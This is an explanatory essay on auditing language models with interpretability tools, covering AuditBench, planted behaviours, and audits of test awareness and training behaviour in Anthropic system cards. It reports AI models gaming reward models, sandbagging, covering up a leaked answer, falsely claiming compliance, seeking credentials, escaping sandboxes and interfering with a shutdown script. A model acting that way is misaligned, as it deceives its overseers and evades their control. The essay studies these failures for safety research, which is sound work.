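Repeating a search helps less than it would if the searches were independent, because a behaviour or model that is hard to audit in one search is also hard to audit in the next. If the searches were independent, five failures at a 35.5 per cent chance of success each would reduce the probability from 10 to about 1.2 per cent.

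In ordinary chat, the investigator found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs (94 per cent) and the deference to users in 17 of 64 (27 per cent). If a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be as easy to find as the first or as hard to find as the second, the average detection rate is 60 per cent. The second column below applies that average rate to every search independently, and the third keeps the two kinds of behaviour separate.

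| Failed searches in a row | Probability left if searches were independent | Probability left with easy and hard behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

After five failures, the true probability is about ten times what the simple calculation gives. The first failed search is mostly evidence against a behaviour that is easy to find. If the model has a hidden behaviour, it is now probably one that is hard to find, so the next search is less likely to succeed.

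The example understates the problem because the 64 runs for each behaviour cover four models, and the behaviour may be easy to find in one model and nearly impossible to find in another. If an auditor's method cannot find a certain behaviour, repeating the search a thousand times will not make it less likely that the model has that behaviour. An auditor who finds nothing with one method therefore does better to try a different one than to repeat it. Chat and Petri, for instance, were good at finding different behaviours.

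### Planted behaviours compared with natural ones

All these figures also apply to natural behaviours only if those are as easy to find as planted ones, a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Their models received narrow training on one explicit behaviour, and earlier research showed that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse.

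They also note that their main results come from a single base model and that better-designed tools might have done better. Another limitation they mention is that they did not remove the faults Llama already had, so an investigator that reported a real but unplanted fault got no credit for it.

In an early version of the benchmark, some of the models had an unplanned fault that made them go on to write the user's reply after finishing an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they scanned and traced it to faulty training data. They retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. They discovered the fault without any white-box tool, by having a language model read what the investigator and its targets had written. Because the fault was so visible, its discovery is little evidence of whether this method would catch subtler ones.

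Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method affects how easy a behaviour is to find. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, in two small language models. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training until all the versions showed it about equally often, so that any remaining difference in detection would come from the training method.

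One of their methods imitated natural development. They altered some of the data in an ordinary stage of a model's training, rather than training a finished model further, so that the model learned the habit along with everything else. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and with steering. They also trained new models on the answers of models that already had the habit. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 16.3 per cent of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models that had learned it directly.

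A prior of 10 per cent would fall to 8.5 per cent at the lower of these rates and to 6.1 per cent at the higher, by the formula for a single failed search. An auditor who assumed the wrong training recipe would draw the wrong conclusion from the failed search. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easier to read because their training texts have an unnatural style, which a model does not pick up when it learns only from another model's answers.

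In their experiments, mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make the setup more like real training, made habits harder to find in some cases and easier in others. Their models had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 70 billion for the AuditBench models, and a preference for Italian food is a poor proxy for deception. They expect behaviours that enter earlier in training to be harder still to detect, but did not test this.

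Their tools also worked best when comparing a model with its version from before the behaviour was planted, but the developer of a new model often has no earlier version known to be free of the problem. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they found little valid signal in them, which fits the doubts about whether SAEs find the same features twice.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, if the training damages the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that narrow training had left many of them worse at ordinary conversation, even though they reliably showed the planted behaviour. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not give reasons when asked. When the researchers retrained 80 models more gently, the logit lens became better at revealing the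 hidden rules, and it improved most in the models that had regained the most general ability.

They also planted biases that a medical model might really acquire, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or prescribing lower doses to Asian patients. Investigators' success again varied with how well the model had kept its normal abilities. Natural behaviours may therefore not always be harder to find. But a detection rate for one kind of planted behaviour does not apply to another kind, let alone to behaviours that nobody planted.

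### Finding habits without finding the objective

In AuditBench, the investigator has to find a behaviour, but step 5 of the argument concerns what a model is optimising for, which a list of behaviours can leave out. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example, which came up in tests of a method that gets models to report what they have learned.

Researchers trained several hundred models with planted behaviours. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each of these models describe its own behaviour when asked, and attached it to new models. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their test. The revised AuditBench results put the best black-box tool at 58.0 per cent, so it is unclear whether the adapter is still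 ahead.

The researchers also tested the adapter on a model that others had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model had 52 habits that the reward model supposedly favoured, all explained by a hidden aim of getting high scores. Over 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter, compared with only two without it. One of the 16 had developed without direct training. But none of the answers stated that the model was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

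An auditor with those 16 answers would know a good deal about the model, but to discover its aim they would have to notice what the habits had in common. If they trained the 16 habits away, the model might still look for other ways to raise its score. Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, so a version trained on models with a unifying aim might do better.

The adapter also raised many false alarms. Two of the test models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. With the adapter, they reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but models that were not sandbagging also reported it in 15.8 per cent of theirs. When a model had none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter still tended to report them. *WaXup* (2026), a later attempt to improve such methods, found that an ordinary adapter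 quickly memorised the 520 models it was trained on.

### The dispute over assurance

People who accept all these results still disagree about how much assurance interpretability could eventually provide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped developers would be able to examine a model before release, much as a doctor scans a patient, and find tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

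Amodei wanted this examination to be a test independent of training. Examining the model's internals could provide evidence separate from its answers, as long as developers did not also train the model to pass the examination. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment illustrates the risk of such training, because an auditor who checked only the features they penalised would probably have missed the misalignment that later returned.

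The target year has not arrived, and AI companies have begun to examine internal representations in their own audits of new models. Results on planted behaviours fall some way short of the goal. Even on the easiest AuditBench models, an investigator with a white-box tool missed the behaviour in more than half of its runs on average. More capable investigators may get more out of the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Black-box tools may also do better on planted behaviours than they would on a commercial model, whose developers train its outputs much more thoroughly.

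Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that interpretability will ever give high confidence. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the idea that interpreting a model can make people sure it is not deceptive. He said that no field of safety should be expected to provide such certainty, but that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful".

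One of his reasons is that several explanations often fit the same result. Researchers once edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced a stored fact, but later work suggested that it had added a stronger signal that overrode the old one. When somebody mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". An auditor could similarly conclude that training had deleted dangerous knowledge when it had only suppressed it.

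Nanda recommends using several imperfect safeguards. How much this helps depends on how much their failures overlap. If two checks each catch half of all bad models, a quarter of the bad models will pass both when the failures are unrelated, but half will pass when both checks fail on the same models. On this view, a white-box tool that does worse than chat on average is still worth using if it catches problems that chat misses. The results for AI regulation show that this can happen, at least when chat is the only alternative.

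He also favours trying the simplest method first. His team studied a model that had interfered with a script meant to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. They read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task first. The interference stopped when they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, so they did not need to look at its activations.

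Segerie (2023) was more sceptical. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he criticised, among other proposals, the plan to list every feature in a model and check each one for danger. He argued that a feature is neither good nor bad in itself, since a model with a feature for guns may only be able to recognise a gun. He thought dangerous properties, such as the ability to manipulate people, come from many features working together. He also doubted that researchers could define a feature precisely enough to claim they had listed them all.

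Segerie repeated a warning from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. A robot that has only worked in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, even if it would take the chance. A search of its activations could then find no plan because none exists yet. The AuditBench model that flattered Anthropic researchers is a mild version of this, since white-box tools that used general questions did not help to find the flattery.

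Parts of his essay are now out of date. He wrote that interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception, and he was unconvinced by the early work on what became SAEs. Since then, researchers at OpenAI have used an SAE to find features that control misaligned answers, and an SAE also helped the AuditBench investigator find a hidden bias. His prediction that ordinary prompting would be more likely than interpretability to reveal deception has held up better, at least for planted behaviours. He also recommended building small demonstrations of dangerous behaviour to study, which is roughly what AuditBench did.

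In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by asking what decision each result lets someone make that they would not otherwise have made, how precisely the researchers describe that decision, and whether anyone has tested that it helps. They also want interpretability methods compared with simpler methods such as prompting and further training, not only with one another.

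AuditBench nearly meets this standard, because it measures whether a tool helps an investigator reach a correct conclusion and includes black-box alternatives. By the same standard, the SAE's success with AI regulation is less impressive, because prompting with a helper did nearly twice as well. An SAE would be more useful if it found behaviours missed by tools that need fewer resources.

Orgad and colleagues argue that no method, including prompting, can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Outsiders can sometimes discover a wrong objective from training records and outcomes alone, as they did with the health-care algorithm, but its developers had written down its target. A language model may acquire aims that appear in no record. A regulator might want proof that such a model has no dangerous mechanism, but Orgad and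 colleagues say that how to prove this is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

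## Checks of internal representations before AI models are released

Unlike the AuditBench investigator, a company auditing its own new model has the training data and can compare the finished model with versions saved earlier in training. Anthropic reports such audits in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. In these reports, Anthropic is assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the internal measurements without access to the models' activations.

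Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. The audit came to focus on whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Fortune (2025) quoted one exchange in which the model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

### Good behaviour that depends on a test

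A language model might avoid harm only when it detects signs of a test, much as a cashier might leave the till alone only because a camera is running. "This is a test" would then be a decision factor, and hardly anyone would accept it as the reason for not doing harm. Testing can't reveal this problem if the model recognises the tests, because "avoid harm" and "avoid harm in tests" then lead to the same answers. In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" likewise led to the same actions.

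Suppose a model never misbehaves when its activations represent the situation as a test, and misbehaves 8 per cent of the time otherwise. If its activations represent 80 per cent of the test scenarios as tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.6 per cent. In real use, where little suggests a test, the rate will be close to 8 per cent.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and discarding only the runs in which it mentions a test would miss those cases. Anthropic therefore also looked for test awareness in the model's activations.

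The underlying concepts are sometimes legitimate. For example, a model that screens email for fraud should respond to signs that a message is fake. An auditor therefore has to find out what the model uses the representation for, and whether the model would still behave well without it.

### Finding and suppressing test awareness

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of the model. They compared the finished model with an early version from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes an assistant's behaviour. For each set of prompts, they ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation had grown since the early version.

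Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activations increased most on tests of misalignment. One feature, which the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the four test sets. For one of these two sets, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary documents. Two features that respond to harmful AI characters and to jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

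A second method exaggerated the difference between two models. If *n* and *o* are the scores that the new and old models give to a possible next word, the exaggerated model uses

*n* + α(*n* − *o*)

If the old model gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the new model gives it 3, the result with α = 1 is 5. Raising α made the model mention tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. This suggests that the new model tended to treat the scenarios as tests even when it did not mention tests, but not that its decisions depended on this tendency.

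To test for dependence, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios in which the model could misbehave. The first set consists of honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

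| Scenarios | Runs that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength on the honeypots. Mentions of tests fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions, so strong interference with the activations was not enough to cause misbehaviour. Even the new model's worst result was better than those of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios without any steering.

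Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another AI model set up scenarios and played the other parts. In one, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to real users' data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone. When the researchers steered against the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Most of the new misbehaviour was similarly compliant, and the model showed little sign of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

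### What the suppression experiment can show

The honeypot result is good evidence that some of the model's restraint depended on directions related to fakery and testing. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 1 per cent rate represents one action in 100 prompts and the 9 per cent rate was the highest of 14 attempts. The control is weaker for the four paired-prompt directions, because their strength varied and the random features matched only the strength of the SAE features.

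In one example, a model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. Steering it against a direction derived from paired prompts made it delete them, which suggests that test awareness can affect a decision without appearing in the text. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded its reasoning.

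The directions might also have represented something besides test awareness. Anthropic considers it unlikely that they included ethical concepts, because neither the paired prompts nor the texts that activated the features concerned good or bad behaviour. But suppressing a feature for suspicious content might simply make a model more gullible, so that it would go along with more harmful requests whether or not it had recognised them as tests.

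The researchers therefore checked whether the four features that had grown during training predicted behaviour without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the features predicted whether it behaved well or badly only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic suggests an innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. It found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, but called its experiments "far from airtight". The low detection rates for planted behaviours suggest that a search with one SAE could easily miss such a feature. Even the innocent mechanism would make tests misleading, because the model would not be reminded of its principles in real use.

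In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an independent commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that test awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results. The model had also improved in situations where it could not tell a test from real use. Steering increased misbehaviour more in the earlier version of the model than in the finished one, which supports this view because it suggests that training brought some improvement that did not depend on recognising tests.

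### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers looked for features that had changed during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, Anthropic also took the following steps to search training transcripts for features it had chosen in advance.

1. Find SAE features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, test awareness and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
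2. Regularly sample transcripts from post-training, and record the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1 per cent by comparison with a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and remove groups in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and read the most worrying ones by hand.

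The fourth step partly answers Segerie's objection that a feature for guns may only mean that a model can recognise a gun. But the number of flags does not measure misconduct, because the threshold would flag about 1 per cent of transcripts even if they were no worse than the reference set.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, so a check of outcomes would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that its own activations represent as moral.

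Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but it says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. The monitoring therefore keeps some of the independence from training that Amodei wanted.

### Accidents, cover-ups and awkward features

Internal evidence can help distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. In one case, an early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared.

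The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the stated margin of error so that the answer would not look suspiciously precise. An auditor could have discovered this part without the features, because the model had described its plan in its written reasoning. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

In another episode, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and it added an unused line to its program stating that it had not. This time its text never mentioned a grader. Anthropic examined the model's activations with an activation verbalizer, its version of the activation oracles in AuditBench. Several of the verbalizer's descriptions were about misleading whoever checked the work.

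Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details, and did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. In another case, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading but the SAE had no active feature for it. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because about a tenth of its descriptions mentioned grading, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but one tool is not much of a check on another if researchers can always attribute disagreements to the limits of one of them.

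Steering experiments showed why developers should not simply delete features with alarming labels. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. A large activation of this feature could precede either a risky act or a refusal, so an auditor cannot predict which from the label alone.

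The researchers also found that directions for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while directions for frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more and destroy less. An auditor asked to pick out illegitimate factors would probably not have chosen calmness. The researchers could seldom trace the changes that training made in such behaviour to particular features. A simple text search of the training data sometimes worked better, turning up examples that had rewarded similar behaviour.

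### How often the model recognised tests

Anthropic estimated how often test awareness was present in Mythos Preview without appearing in its text. It started with transcripts of automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts a model through invented scenarios, and removed the transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation. It then used the verbalizer to describe the model's activations just before each reply in the remaining transcripts.

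Of these replies, 7.6 per cent showed signs of test awareness, which was mostly unspoken, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 83.0 per cent showed no signs. Test awareness was more common in certain scenarios, such as those about an AI facing shutdown. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company. Only seven, or roughly 0.3 per cent, showed signs of test awareness.

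The control makes it unlikely that the verbalizer describes every conversation as a test. But the coding sessions were mostly routine, while the audits were dramatic. In one audit, a shopping assistant for an illegal market received a request to buy weapons-grade uranium. The verbalizer might describe any conversation like that as a test, even a real one. Anthropic notes that the rate in real high-stakes use could be higher than in its coding sessions. A simple probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 7.6 per cent figure depends a good deal on the choice of tool.

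The researchers repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of the model, using directions for recognising a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used directions from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model behaved better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

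### From internal findings to a risk judgement

In a later system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The measured effects of this test awareness on behaviour were modest. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations represented those actions as transgressions while it took them.

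Despite these findings, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models as low or very low. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company's rating of "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The increase was therefore a response to models' behavior. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

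The rating was also low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. It is hard to say how much the interpretability research affected the rating.

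Mythos 5.2's result on a sandbox test needs the kind of check that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program. Most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

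The improvement could therefore reflect greater respect for boundaries, better recognition of tests, or both. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 per cent, while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, which is some evidence that recognition doesn't explain all of the improvement. Suppressing test awareness during these tasks would be a more direct check. Anthropic says the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

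### Representations a model can put into words

Verbalizers and SAEs can both pick up information that plays no part in a decision. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a set of representations that seems more closely tied to deliberate reasoning. They started from a theory about the human brain. People cannot access most of their brain's activity, but they can describe, control and reason with a small part of it. The theory holds that this part works like a shared workspace, whose contents many other processes can use.

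To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, where each entry shows how fast one output of a calculation changes with one input. TCAV uses one row of such a table, the gradient for one output. The Jacobian lens uses these derivatives to connect activations with words. The researchers call the representations it picks out the J-space, and found them in a band of the model's middle layers.

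Two kinds of evidence suggest that Claude uses the information in its J-space rather than just carrying it. First, the same content can serve many tasks. Once "France" is in the J-space, for instance, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Second, when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

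This might help an auditor with Chalmers's question about what the rest of a system does with a representation. If "grader" appears in the J-space while a model plans its answer, the concept is available to the model's reasoning, which makes it a better candidate for a decision factor than a concept that a probe can merely detect. The auditor would still have to change the representation and see whether the answer changed. The auditor also could not tell from the concept's presence whether the model aimed to satisfy, deceive or ignore the grader.

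Finding nothing concerning in a model's J-space would be less informative. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not depend on the J-space, so a bias that works as automatically as grammar, such as a slight preference for certain names on résumés, might not appear there. Because the method looks for what a model can put into words, it would probably also miss the concepts that worried Kim, for which people have no word.

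### Outside checks

Anthropic invited specialists to comment on the J-space paper and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the paper was being revised, partly in response to these exchanges. This process resembles peer review and is useful for the same reasons, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

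*J-Space*, an explanation published on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. It also cautions that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The reproduction shows that other people can run the method, but the claims about Claude still depend on Anthropic's measurements.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic reconciled this with its internal findings by suggesting that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training had made this recognition more prominent. How often the model mentions tests also varies widely. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a figure of about 13 per cent, compared with over 80 per cent on the honeypots.

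The institute, METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI systems) and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. But he wrote that such judgements in borderline cases "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides informally whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider therefore could not work out the rating from the internal measurements, even if they accepted all of them.

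Much of the measuring also relies on Claude. A version of Mythos Preview produced the verbalizer's descriptions, and a pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts. If these models share a blind spot with the model under examination, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Using another company's models as judges would partly check for this.

Outsiders can test some of the tools. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a method that trains Claude to explain its own activations. The company also released the code and a website for trying the method on several open models. In one easily verified example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. Other researchers can plant a behaviour in an open model and count how often the explanations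 are wrong, although the error rate for Claude might differ.
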